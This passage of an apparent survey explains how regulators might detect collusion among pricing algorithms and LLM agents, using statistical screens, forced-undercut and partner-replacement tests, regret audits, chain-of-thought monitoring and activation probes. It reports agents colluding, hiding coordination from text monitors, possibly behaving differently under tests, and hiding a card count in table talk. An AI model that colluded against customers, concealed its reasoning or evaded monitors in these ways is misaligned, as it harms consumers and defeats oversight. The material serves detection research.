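Estimating how much seller A's prices influence seller B's takes a lot of data. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 combinations of A's last price, B's last price and B's next price. A shop that changes its price ten times a day would produce about one observation per combination, on average, in a year. Small samples also bias these estimates upwards, so unrelated sellers can appear to influence each other.

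### Groups that do more than their members

The measures so far compare agents two at a time, but a group can be coordinated in ways that don't show in any single agent's behaviour. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for this with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the sum must equal a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see the other guesses or know how many agents are playing.

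Agents that all think alike do badly, because the group can only succeed if some agents guess differently from the others. If the target is 194 and ten agents each guess 19, the sum is 190, which is too low. If they all then guess 20, the sum is 200, which is too high.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the game's instructions, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third added both personas and a request to think about what the others might guess. The success rates didn't differ significantly.

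One of Riedl's measures asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate guesses do:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess was from an equal share of the target. A positive value suggests that the group as a whole carries information that the individual guesses don't.

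Another measure takes two agents' current guesses and asks what they reveal about the same agents' next guesses. It splits this information into four parts:

$$I = U_1 + U_2 + R + \text{Syn}$$

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information available from only one agent's guess, $R$ (redundancy) is the information available from either guess, and Syn (synergy) is the information available only from the two together. For example, suppose what happens next depends on whether two agents guessed on the same side of their equal share. One guess alone gives no information about what happens next, but it can be predicted from both guesses together.

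Riedl recalculated these measures on shuffled data to see what values they would take by chance. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes stable roles, while shuffling rounds disrupts how the agents adjust to one another over time.

On the measure based on the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The combined evidence from all 600 groups was still very strong, so the effect seems to be a slight tendency across many groups. An investigator with only one group would learn almost nothing from this measure.

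The synergy measure flagged more groups, but the results depended heavily on the comparison. It was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the prompt asking agents to think about others. In a finer-grained analysis that removed trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed and the groups asked to think about others failed. Riedl then compared the groups with simulated agents that each follow the feedback mechanically and ignore everyone else. Only the groups asked to think about others passed that test.

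The simulated comparison is more relevant because all the agents receive the same feedback, which is a common cause. It supports Riedl's conclusion that this prompt made the agents complement one another. So does a separate measure, on which only the groups given this prompt showed clear alignment. But the result comes from a single task and is sensitive to the method. It also concerns a helpful kind of coordination, whereas two sellers that keep prices high by doing the same thing might show a lot of redundancy and no synergy.

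### When the common cause is the model

An observer can at least try to measure shared costs. But two copies of a model have the same weights, which determine how they respond to every possible input, so they may react in the same way to a detail that the observer didn't record.

In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much similarity remains between agents' bids after accounting for everything the agents were told. They gave 20 models from 19 developers three prompts each, had the resulting 60 agents bid in simulated auctions, and predicted the bids from six features of each order.

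| What the observer accounts for | Two agents with the same model | Two agents with different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, with their squares and interactions | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

At a low temperature, the unexplained parts of the agents' bids were correlated, both between different models and between copies of the same model. Better controls removed the correlation between different models but not the one between copies. At a temperature of 1.0, the correlation between copies was no longer distinguishable from zero. It also varied between developers, from −0.05 to 0.17.

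A correlation of 0.053 is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting it in one pair of bidders, an observer would need about 2,800 auctions. But similarity can cost the seller money even if every bidder's own record looks normal. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, and the higher bid wins. Independent bids give the seller 0.67 on average, while identical bids give 0.50. Each bidder's record looks the same in both cases, so no test that reads one record at a time can tell them apart. (At a correlation of 0.053, the loss would be far smaller.)

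Xu and colleagues treat this dependence as a form of collusion. However, if it comes only from shared weights, it results from a common cause that happens to harm the seller.

### Choosing a fair comparison

An observer who can't measure a common cause can try to find a comparison group that shares it. The easiest comparison is to shuffle the records, pairing one seller's prices with the other's from different days, but this removes the effect of shared costs along with any coordination. In the cost example, the shuffled correlation would be close to 0, so the actual correlation of 0.8 would look like overwhelming evidence of coordination, even though the sellers didn't coordinate. Shuffling only among days with the same cost would avoid this mistake, provided the observer knew the cost.

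Real auction data show how misleading shuffling can be. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids on Ethereum, a blockchain where firms called builders bid to have their block of transactions added next. They removed what public information could explain from the bids, then compared pairs of builders with at least 1,000 auctions in common. The most similar 5% of pairs had correlations above 0.909, compared with 0.050 in shuffled data.

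Much of this similarity came from single operators that legally ran several bidding identities. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could link to one operator, a screen meant to flag no more than 5% of ordinary pairs would still have had to ignore correlations below 0.81. That threshold fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at the same times. More data wouldn't lower it further, because the similarity is real and not a sampling error. However, nobody has established that all the remaining pairs are innocent, and if some are coordinating, the right threshold is lower.

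A better comparison would use agents that share the model but can't respond to each other. Suppose copies of one model set prices for shops in different cities, and their prices have a correlation of 0.30 after the investigator accounts for costs. If copies in the same city have a correlation of 0.45, the shared model can explain 0.30 of it. Only the remaining 0.15 could come from the agents responding to each other, and local events might explain some of that. The investigator would have to know which sellers use which model.

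If no such group exists, simulations can take its place. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes simulating Q-learning sellers under different assumptions about how their owners chose the settings, then testing which simulated price distribution matches the recorded one. This could work well if the real sellers use Q-learning in a similar market, but if they use another method, a poor match shows only that the simulation was wrong. If the agents are language models and an investigator has their text, the investigator can also compare the factors the agents say influenced their prices with the factors the prices actually reflect, as *Faithful yet Collusive* does.

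### What a flag is worth

Like Ghanem's detector, screens can produce more false alarms than correct detections when coordination is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets are coordinated, and a screen detects 90% of coordinated markets and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 18 coordinated markets and 49 others, so only 27% of the 67 flagged markets are coordinated.

| Screen | Coordinated markets flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
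|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 84% detection, 16% false alarms | 17 | 157 | 10% |
| Two independent 90%/5% screens that must agree | 16 | 2 | 87% |

The third row shows the results if the Swiss program's 84% accuracy applied equally to collusive and competitive cases. The program would then be useful in a region where half the tenders were rigged, but much less useful for searching the whole economy. Rules that seem sensible can also fail completely. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues recall that the US Department of Justice had a unit in the 1970s that investigated identical bids at government auctions and uncovered no conspiracies in six years.

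Combining screens helps most if they make different mistakes. The last row assumes that a false alarm from one screen does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Correlation and mutual information would both flag two sellers who share an unmeasured cost, so agreement between these two screens adds little. Dependence between prices, together with a break that does not coincide with a software release or cost change, would be more convincing.

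Abrantes-Metz and Bajari compare a screen to a casino supervisor who notices an improbable result. The supervisor can't prove cheating but would be wise to watch the table. In the example above, a flag raises the chance that a market is coordinated from 2% to 27%. That is enough to justify asking firms for cost records or examining the market more closely, but not to justify a penalty.

When a screen flags a possible human cartel, investigators can search for messages between the firms. Harrington and Imhof describe how a screen of the South African cement industry led to a surprise inspection, after which firms applied for leniency and the authorities won convictions. If software has coordinated tacitly, such a search may find no agreement, and the firms may have none to confess to. Investigators would learn more from the pricing programs themselves, ideally in a form that still runs.

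## Testing agents by changing what they face

In any test of recorded behaviour, the effect of a common cause, such as a shared supplier, can look like coordination. An investigator who can run the sellers' pricing programs can avoid this problem by cutting one seller's price. The supplier didn't cause that cut, so any change in the other seller's price must be a response to it.

Several changes of this kind are useful, and they rule out different explanations for agents that act alike:

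| Change | Informative result | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to undercut | The other cuts its price | Sellers that ignore each other and share a common cause |
| Force one seller to raise its price | The other cuts its price | Ordinary competition, in which the other would raise its price too |
| Replace one seller with a stranger | High prices collapse | A mistake that each seller would make with any partner |
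| Hide each seller's prices from the other | High prices persist | Punishment of the rival's price cuts |
| Reward agents for differing | They stop matching | A fixed habit that the agents share |
| Give each agent its own randomness | Matching persists | Random choices that happen to be synchronised |

### Forcing a price

The undercut that Calvano and colleagues forced on their programs has become the standard test. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) adapts it to language models:

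1. Let the sellers play for a while, then copy the whole market, including both agents.
2. In the copy, force one seller to undercut for a single round. It charges either the most profitable price for that round or 10% less than its own usual price.
3. Run the original and the copy for six rounds with the same random seeds, which limits differences due to chance.
4. Compare the rival's prices, and the undercutting seller's profits, between the two.

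The result counts as punishment only if the rival clearly responds and the undercut doesn't pay. If the rival responds but the most profitable undercut still pays, the response is too weak to count as punishment.

A price cut in response to a rival's cut isn't enough to show coordination, because competing sellers also follow each other down. A later recovery in prices is weak evidence too. Competition alone wouldn't cause it, but even the random tables of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso often returned to their old prices.

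Forcing a price rise helps distinguish coordination from competition, because a competing seller would raise its own price in response. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Q-learning programs that valued future profits cut their prices after a forced rise as well as after a forced cut, so they were reacting to any departure from the usual pattern. Short-sighted programs responded to neither. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, add that programs sometimes settle on outcomes worse for them than competition and penalise departures from those too. A tester therefore has to check the price level as well as the reaction.

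The length of the test also matters. Frick compares the undercutting seller's profits over 100 rounds with what it would have earned without undercutting, and repeats this at different stages of training. The trained programs punished the undercutting for one round, then raised their prices in small matching steps. Instead of cutting or raising a price for one round, researchers can also hold one seller's price just above the competitive level permanently, as *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) does with Q-learning programs. This shows whether the rival would eventually raise its price again on its own.

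Results from a single market condition may not be representative. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) forced one power producer to deviate in three simulated markets. In one low-demand market, the other producers clearly punished it and then returned to their earlier bids. In the other low-demand market, the response was uneven, and in the medium-demand market, the deviating producer kept its gain.

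If the programs are frozen, an auditor can map every response instead of testing one at a time. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* draws a point for each combination of prices and an arrow to the combination that the programs would choose next. With two sellers and 15 prices, the map has 225 points. For Q-learning programs, the collusion index correlates strongly with how many arrows lead directly to where prices settle, and with how far the routes between other points run through a single point. An LLM agent that reads 100 past rounds and its own notes can face far too many situations to map this way.

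### Changing the partner, the information or the randomness

Replacing an agent's partner with one it hasn't learned alongside separates what the agent does by itself from what depends on a shared history. The mistaken twins from the first section would keep charging 1.925 with a new partner, at least until they collected new data. Q-learning programs usually stop charging high prices when their partner is replaced. Further learning soon restored high prices for Calvano's programs, but not for those in Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn's *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). The initial drop in prices suggests that each program had adapted to its particular partner, but it can't show whether the programs did so by learning to punish.

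Hiding the rival's prices seems a more direct test of punishment, since a seller can't punish a cut it doesn't know about. It can still punish itself, however. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, shows that programs can learn reward-and-punishment strategies that don't depend on the rival's actions at all. Suppose a program charges 1.80 after charging 1.80, but charges 1.45 for several rounds after any other price. An undercut then costs it several rounds of low profit even if its rival never notices. Checking whether a program takes rivals' prices as an input would miss this. (Sales figures can also give away a rival's price cut, so a tester may need to hide or replace those too.)

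Rewarding agents for making different choices tests whether their matching choices respond to incentives, as in the divergence treatment of Ballestero and colleagues. If two shops' agents keep choosing the same promotion day after their owners start rewarding them for choosing different ones, they probably match because the agents are similar.

Giving each agent its own randomness works like making the mistaken twins run their price tests in different weeks. It corrects their mistake but doesn't affect sellers that punish each other. For language models, raising the temperature adds randomness, and it weakened the correlation between copies' bids in experiments by Xu and colleagues. But it may also change how well the agents bid, so a cleaner test would keep the temperature fixed and put a different random number in each agent's prompt.

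### Collusion that outlasts its reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) applied several of these changes to pairs of language models that had already started colluding. The agents checked each other's work rather than setting prices. Each agent judged whether a piece of code had a bug, exchanged short messages with its partner, and then accepted or rejected the partner's work. A rule allowed agents to accept work only on the basis of the partner's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and messages were limited to 200, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. But agents earned points when their verdict matched whether the work was correct, and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting.

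These agents could talk, and 5 of the 15 Gemini pairs and 4 of the 15 DeepSeek pairs had openly agreed to accept each other's work. In the other pairs, acceptance began without an explicit agreement. The experiment is therefore evidence about what sustains collusion in general rather than about tacit coordination alone.

Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then resumed the same history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

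| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
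| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to maintain it. Open agreement made little difference to whether collusion lasted, but it did affect where in the agents' memory the collusion was stored. Deleting past messages left collusion at 96% in Gemini pairs with an open agreement but reduced it to 22% in Gemini pairs without one.

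The zeros for replacement are misleading because they arise only from the newcomer's refusal to accept unverified work. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna (down from 88% with its old partner), 56% for Gemini (down from 100%) and 99% for DeepSeek. Most of the behaviour therefore continued without a cooperative partner, which looks more like an individual habit than coordination. The drop for Gemini suggests that its agents were also responding to their partners.

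If the reward continued, the newcomer often joined in. Collusion re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time in both cases. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

The most effective remedy was lifting the message limit, which made the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This weakens the comparison with price fixing, because sellers who fix prices could compete at any time but earn more by not competing. Cahyono also selected pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might have stopped more readily.

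A small pricing pilot shows why such tests need a baseline from fresh agents. In three markets, two GPT-6-Luna sellers had settled in a range of prices that counted as collusive. Prices stayed in that range in all of the next 30 rounds when neither seller was replaced, in 9 when one was, and in 1 when both were. The fresh sellers opened above the monopoly price, so customers would have been worse off even though replacement seems to have ended the collusion.

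### Auditing a seller's regret

All the tests so far require someone to intervene. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only the data a pricing program logs while it operates. On their definition, a seller isn't colluding if it makes approximately the best reply to its market, whatever the other sellers do. The audit estimates how far the seller falls short of that, using a measure called calibrated regret or swap regret:

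$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\max_{q}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\Big[(q-c)\,x_t(q)-(p-c)\,x_t(p)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $c$ is the cost of a unit, and $x_t(q)$ is the share of customers the seller would have served in round $t$ at price $q$, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Each price $p$ the seller charged has a best replacement, the single price $q$ that would have earned the most in the rounds where the seller charged $p$. The regret is the total gain from making all these replacements, divided by $T$.

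Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market always charge the monopoly price of 1.925. Each earns 0.337 per round but could have earned 0.412 by charging 1.66, so each has a regret of about 0.074. If both always charge 1.473, neither could have earned more at another price, so the regret is zero. If both always charge 1.80, the regret is 0.037, half of what it is at the monopoly price, but the sellers still collect about 91% of the gain from collusion.

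Regret does not account for how rivals would have reacted to a different price. The mistaken twins therefore have the same regret, 0.074, as sellers that hold the monopoly price through punishment, and both fail the audit. Hartline and his co-authors accept this because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain, so a regulator can reasonably expect sellers to use one.

**Why the measure depends on the seller's own price.** A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over all rounds. In an example from Hartline, Long and Zhang, seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise customers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. This earns 0.178 per round, while the best single price would earn 0.177, so the seller has no regret on the simpler measure. But it would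 have earned 0.013 more per round by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

The audit is designed to allow sellers' prices to move together. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more on weekdays, and each may be choosing its best response to the market. But the audit can therefore miss similar pricing that is harmful. Xu and colleagues report that regret audits don't distinguish bidders whose bids are correlated from honest bidders, because the correlation doesn't raise their regret above the level in an honest market.

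### What the audit needs

For every round, the auditor needs the seller's price, the quantity it sold, and the probability its program assigned to each possible price. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the seller's cost, but doesn't need rivals' prices or the program's source code. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends this kind of regulation partly because it keeps source code private.

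An auditor can use the probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller didn't charge. Suppose a program charges 1.66 with a probability of 5% and serves 62% of customers when it does. The auditor counts each of those rounds as 0.62/0.05 = 12.4 and every other round as 0. These values average 0.05 × 12.4 = 0.62, the correct share, but they vary so much that the estimate needs many rounds.

With $k$ possible prices, a highest price of $\bar p$, a regret threshold of $r$, an error rate of α and a probability of at least $\underline{\pi}$ for every price, this many rounds are enough:

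$$T=2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

The formula gives the number of rounds needed to guarantee that a seller with a regret of at most $r$ will probably pass and one with at least $2r$ will probably fail. To be sure of catching monopoly pricing in the two-seller market, $r$ must be about 0.037. With 15 prices up to 1.97, an error rate of 5% and a minimum probability of 1% for each price, the formula gives roughly 120 billion rounds, which would take more than 3,700 years at one price per second. This is the worst case and an audit may need far less data in practice, but the guarantee clearly isn't suited to a shop that changes its price ten times a day. The program would also have to choose a random price in about 15% of rounds, which costs the seller money.

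*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller try every price. If the seller never uses a price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much there as at the next lower price it did use, since customers don't buy more when the price goes up. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes everyone would have bought. This lets a seller avoid a few prices and still pass, but it puts the burden of proof on the seller. A seller that always charged 1.473 would fail despite competing, because the auditor would have to allow for equally high sales at 1.97. The seller's estimated regret would be about 0.23, three times that of actual monopoly pricing.

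Uncertainty about costs creates the opposite problem, because a seller charging more than the competitive price can pass the audit. In a simulation by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, two Q-learning programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would pass if the auditor considered 0.3 a plausible cost. In the two-seller market, constant monopoly pricing by a seller with a unit cost of 1 would look perfectly competitive if the auditor assumed a cost of 1.53. Auditors therefore still need to investigate costs when they use the refinement.

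### High prices without threats

A more basic objection is that high prices can arise even when one seller passes the audit and the other makes no threats. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove this for two sellers with identical products and no costs. Customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and competition drives the price close to zero. The argument goes as follows:

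1. The first seller, called the learner, uses an algorithm whose regret shrinks towards zero against any rival. It passes the audit.
2. The second seller picks a random price between 0 and 1 in every round and ignores what the learner does. It can't threaten anyone, because nothing the learner does affects its prices.
3. If the learner charges $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. This is highest at 0.50, so that is where the learner settles.
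4. The learner then earns 0.25 per round. The random seller makes the sale when its price is below 0.50, which happens half the time at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125. Customers pay 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.
5. The second seller can do better with a different fixed mix of prices. Suppose its price is at least $p$ with probability $c/p$, for any $p$ between $c$ and 1. The learner then earns $c$ at any price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the mix makes a price just under 1 its best choice. The second seller wins whenever it charges less than that and earns $c\ln(1/c)$. This is highest when $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37.
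6. Both sellers now earn about 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74, roughly three quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find the same level numerically.

Prices stay well above the competitive level even if the second seller doesn't find the ideal mix, as long as its strategy earns it at least as much as uniformly random pricing would. The learner profits too. If the learner has no swap regret and the second seller uses its best fixed mix, neither can gain substantially by switching to another algorithm. This challenges Calvano and Harrington's view that sellers can sustain high prices only through threats or by failing to optimise.

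Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the second seller would fail the audit. In the simple example, it earns 0.125 but could earn almost 0.50 by always charging slightly less than the learner. They point out that two sellers can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while keeping prices above the competitive level, so the remedy is to audit every seller. They also support the stricter measure with an example of a market in which both sellers pass under the best-single-price measure but prices are still too high.

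The reply is correct about what the audit can exclude, but it depends on how strict the audit is. In the earlier example of slow and fast online sellers, the slow one charges 1.64 and both earn more than they would by competing. If the fast seller is a learner, it has no regret, and the slow seller's regret is only about 0.017. An audit with the threshold of 0.037 calculated earlier would probably pass both, given enough data. The auditor could lower the threshold, but halving it requires four times as many rounds.

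Failing the second seller may also be unfair. It makes no threats, and its strategy is profitable, even if it could earn more in any single round by undercutting. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of collusion may need to include such cases. Forcing the learner to undercut would reveal nothing, because the second seller wouldn't react. Replacing the second seller with another learner would be more informative, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two learners of certain common types drive prices down to the competitive level in this market.

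### Limits in practice

**Access.** Rerunning an LLM agent requires the same model, prompt, notes and history, but providers withdraw old models, as Ballestero and colleagues found. A regulator could require firms to keep each agent's prompt, notes and history, but the model itself usually belongs to another company. The regret audit avoids this problem only if the seller's program records the probability of each price it could set. An LLM agent that simply names a price doesn't record these probabilities. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that if a program adjusts slowly, an auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears over a period.

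**Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test.** Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran. Hartline, Long and Zhang give this as a reason not to rely on simulated inputs, since a pricing program could hide collusion in the same way. An LLM agent may also notice interference if its log contains a price it never chose, so it is better to change the rival's price and watch how the agent responds. Even open oversight can affect models differently. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, found that a price veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices high under every kind of oversight they tried.

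**Agents that keep learning.** A test of a frozen program applies only to the strategy it had when it was frozen. If the live program keeps learning, it may start or stop punishing undercuts within a month. Testing the live program can change its strategy, because it learns from each forced undercut. The same can happen with an LLM agent that records the test in its notes. Testers can avoid this by using copies, and can make new ones at regular intervals to see whether the responses change. They should also run some copies with learning switched on, since a replacement agent that lowers prices at first may do little good if the new pair soon learns to raise them again.

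## Reading the agents' reasoning and internal states

Rerunning agents takes a lot of work, and an overseer who could read their reasoning might not need to do it. Fish and colleagues found that LLM agents' plans sometimes mention a fear of price wars. *Faithful yet Collusive* examines more broadly whether written reasoning reveals collusion. According to its subtitle, monitoring that reasoning "cannot detect collusion".

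### Comparing what agents write with what they do

Dohun Lee and Park tested nine models, with 6 or 10 runs for each. In each run, copies of the same model competed in the two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its own last price, its rival's last price and its total profit so far, and had to reason step by step before naming a price. In half the runs, the researchers added to the prompt that a lower price may attract customers.

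The researchers then compared two graphs, one of the influences the agents wrote about and one of the influences in the records:

1. A second language model reads the text from each round and lists every claim that one thing affects another, such as a rival's price affecting sales. A link goes into the first graph if it appears in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.
2. Two statistical methods, one of them Granger causality, search the recorded prices, sales and profits for links of the same kind. These form the second graph.
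3. The comparison covers four quantities: the agent's own price, the rival's price, the agent's sales and its profit. Six links between them are possible.
4. The match score is $(3J+2\varphi+1)/6$, where $J$ is the number of links in both graphs divided by the number in either, and $\varphi$ is the share of common links that point the same way.

Suppose each graph has five links and they have four in common, three of which point the same way. Then $J$ is 4/6, $\varphi$ is 3/4 and the score is 0.75. (Most of the published scores fit this formula, which can't go below 0.17.)

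A separate comparison concerns intent. Keywords label each round's text as competitive, cooperative or neutral. The price gets the same kind of label: competitive if it is clearly below the rival's previous price, cooperative if clearly above, and neutral otherwise. If $s_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of rounds with label $k$ in the text and in the prices, and $m_k$ is their average, the gap is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k s_k\log_2\frac{s_k}{m_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k b_k\log_2\frac{b_k}{m_k}$$

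The gap is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If an agent's text is cooperative in 60% of rounds and its prices are cooperative in 20%, with the rest neutral, the gap is 0.12.

| Model | Collusion index (Δ) | Match of influences | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
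| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.69 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.29 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −1.38 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.66 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The index values here differ from the published ones, which are 0.98 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.56 for GPT-5, because Dohun Lee and Park used 0.183 and 0.316 as the competitive and monopoly profits. This market's demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. The published index reaches 1.16 in some rounds, but an index above 1 would mean that sellers earned more than the monopoly profit, which is impossible. With the right values, Haiku 4.5's profit is barely above the competitive level and Mistral's is below it.

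### Whether the text gives collusion away

An overseer can't reliably detect collusion by looking for agents whose stated reasoning doesn't match their behaviour. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, yet it still earned more than sellers would under competition. Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and had one of the worst matches, but its stated intent fitted its prices well.

The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.30 between collusion and the match score, but the figures in its table give +0.50. Neither value is conclusive with nine models. Without Sonnet 4.5 the correlation is 0.95, so among the other eight, the models that earned more also tended to describe the influences on them better, which may be because more capable models do both.

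But an overseer can also search the text for statements about cooperating, and the paper's subtitle claims more than its data support on this point. *Faithful yet Collusive* concedes that a regulator could have identified coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. None of the six open models (Mistral and those below it in the table) used cooperative language, and in markets with two sellers, none earned more than the competitive profit. A search for such language might therefore have worked quite well in this sample. The researchers did not test one, so the paper does not report how many colluding runs it would catch or how many false alarms it would produce.

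Both measures also work poorly when collusion succeeds. The intent measure rates two sellers as neutral if both charge 1.925 in every round, just as it does if both charge 1.473. The tests behind the second graph only work when prices change. In the three-seller runs the paper details, Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds. Its text referred to every rival, but the tests found only one of the six possible influences between sellers. The text may have been accurate and the prices too steady to confirm it. Forcing one seller to undercut its rivals would have settled the question.

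The samples are small. Sonnet 4.5 had six runs in each market, three per prompt. With three sellers and the first prompt, its index averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69, so another three runs could have given very different results.

### What happens when someone penalises the text

Written reasoning is useful evidence only while nothing pushes the model to change what it writes. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that monitoring this reasoning is fragile under optimisation pressure, and they cite Baker and colleagues (2025) on the risk that such pressure leads models to obscure their reasoning.

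As with hidden signals, penalising visible collusion can make it harder to detect. Suppose 40 of 100 runs end with high prices, and the agents write about cooperating in 30 of those 40. A developer then trains the model with a penalty for such text. The agents could start competing, or they could keep prices high and stop writing about cooperation. If 35 of 100 runs still end with high prices but only 5 of them contain such text, a monitor that reads the text would show a fall from 30 runs to 5, although the number of high-price runs fell only from 40 to 35.

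Fining firms for what their agents write could have a similar effect without any training, since firms could pick prompts and models that produce harmless-looking text. To keep the text informative, an overseer would do better to base penalties on the agents' behaviour and use the text to decide what to investigate.

### How a probe works

An agent's internal states are harder to disguise than its text, because they aren't produced for a reader. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to estimate whether some property is present, in this case whether the agent is colluding.

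To train one, Rose and colleagues recorded activations from the middle layers of each model at the last word-piece of an agent's message. They labelled each record as coming from a colluder or an honest agent, put all the activations on a common scale, and fitted a logistic regression. The regression finds the direction $d$ in activation space that best separates the two groups. A new agent with activations $z$ gets the score $s = z\cdot d$. For example, if each agent had only two activations, $d = (0.8, −0.6)$ and $z = (1.5, −0.5)$ would give $s = 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5$.

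Collusion involves several agents, so their scores have to be combined. For four agents with scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.4 and −0.2, the simplest rule uses the highest score, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8, but it assumes that exactly two agents collude. A third uses the similarity between the agents' activations instead of the scores. The other two rules train an additional classifier on the whole group's scores or activations.

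### Committees and card counters

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test these rules. They train the probes on committees of four agents that discuss a case and vote between two options. In half the runs, two members have a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push the worse option. They then test the probes on two sets of different tasks. In one set, colluders try to get flawed code approved, promote a stock or slant a news story. In the other, four agents play blackjack, and one colluder hides the card count in casual table talk, using a code the pair invented, so that its partner knows when to bet heavily.

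The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Other tasks, best rule | Other tasks, worst rule | Blackjack, best rule | Blackjack, worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
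| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The best scores are impressive, but no rule was best in every case, so an overseer wouldn't know in advance which to trust. A rule with a high AUROC can also miss many colluding runs when false alarms must be rare. On Llama's other tasks, the best rule caught only 38% of colluding runs when it could flag at most 1% of honest ones.

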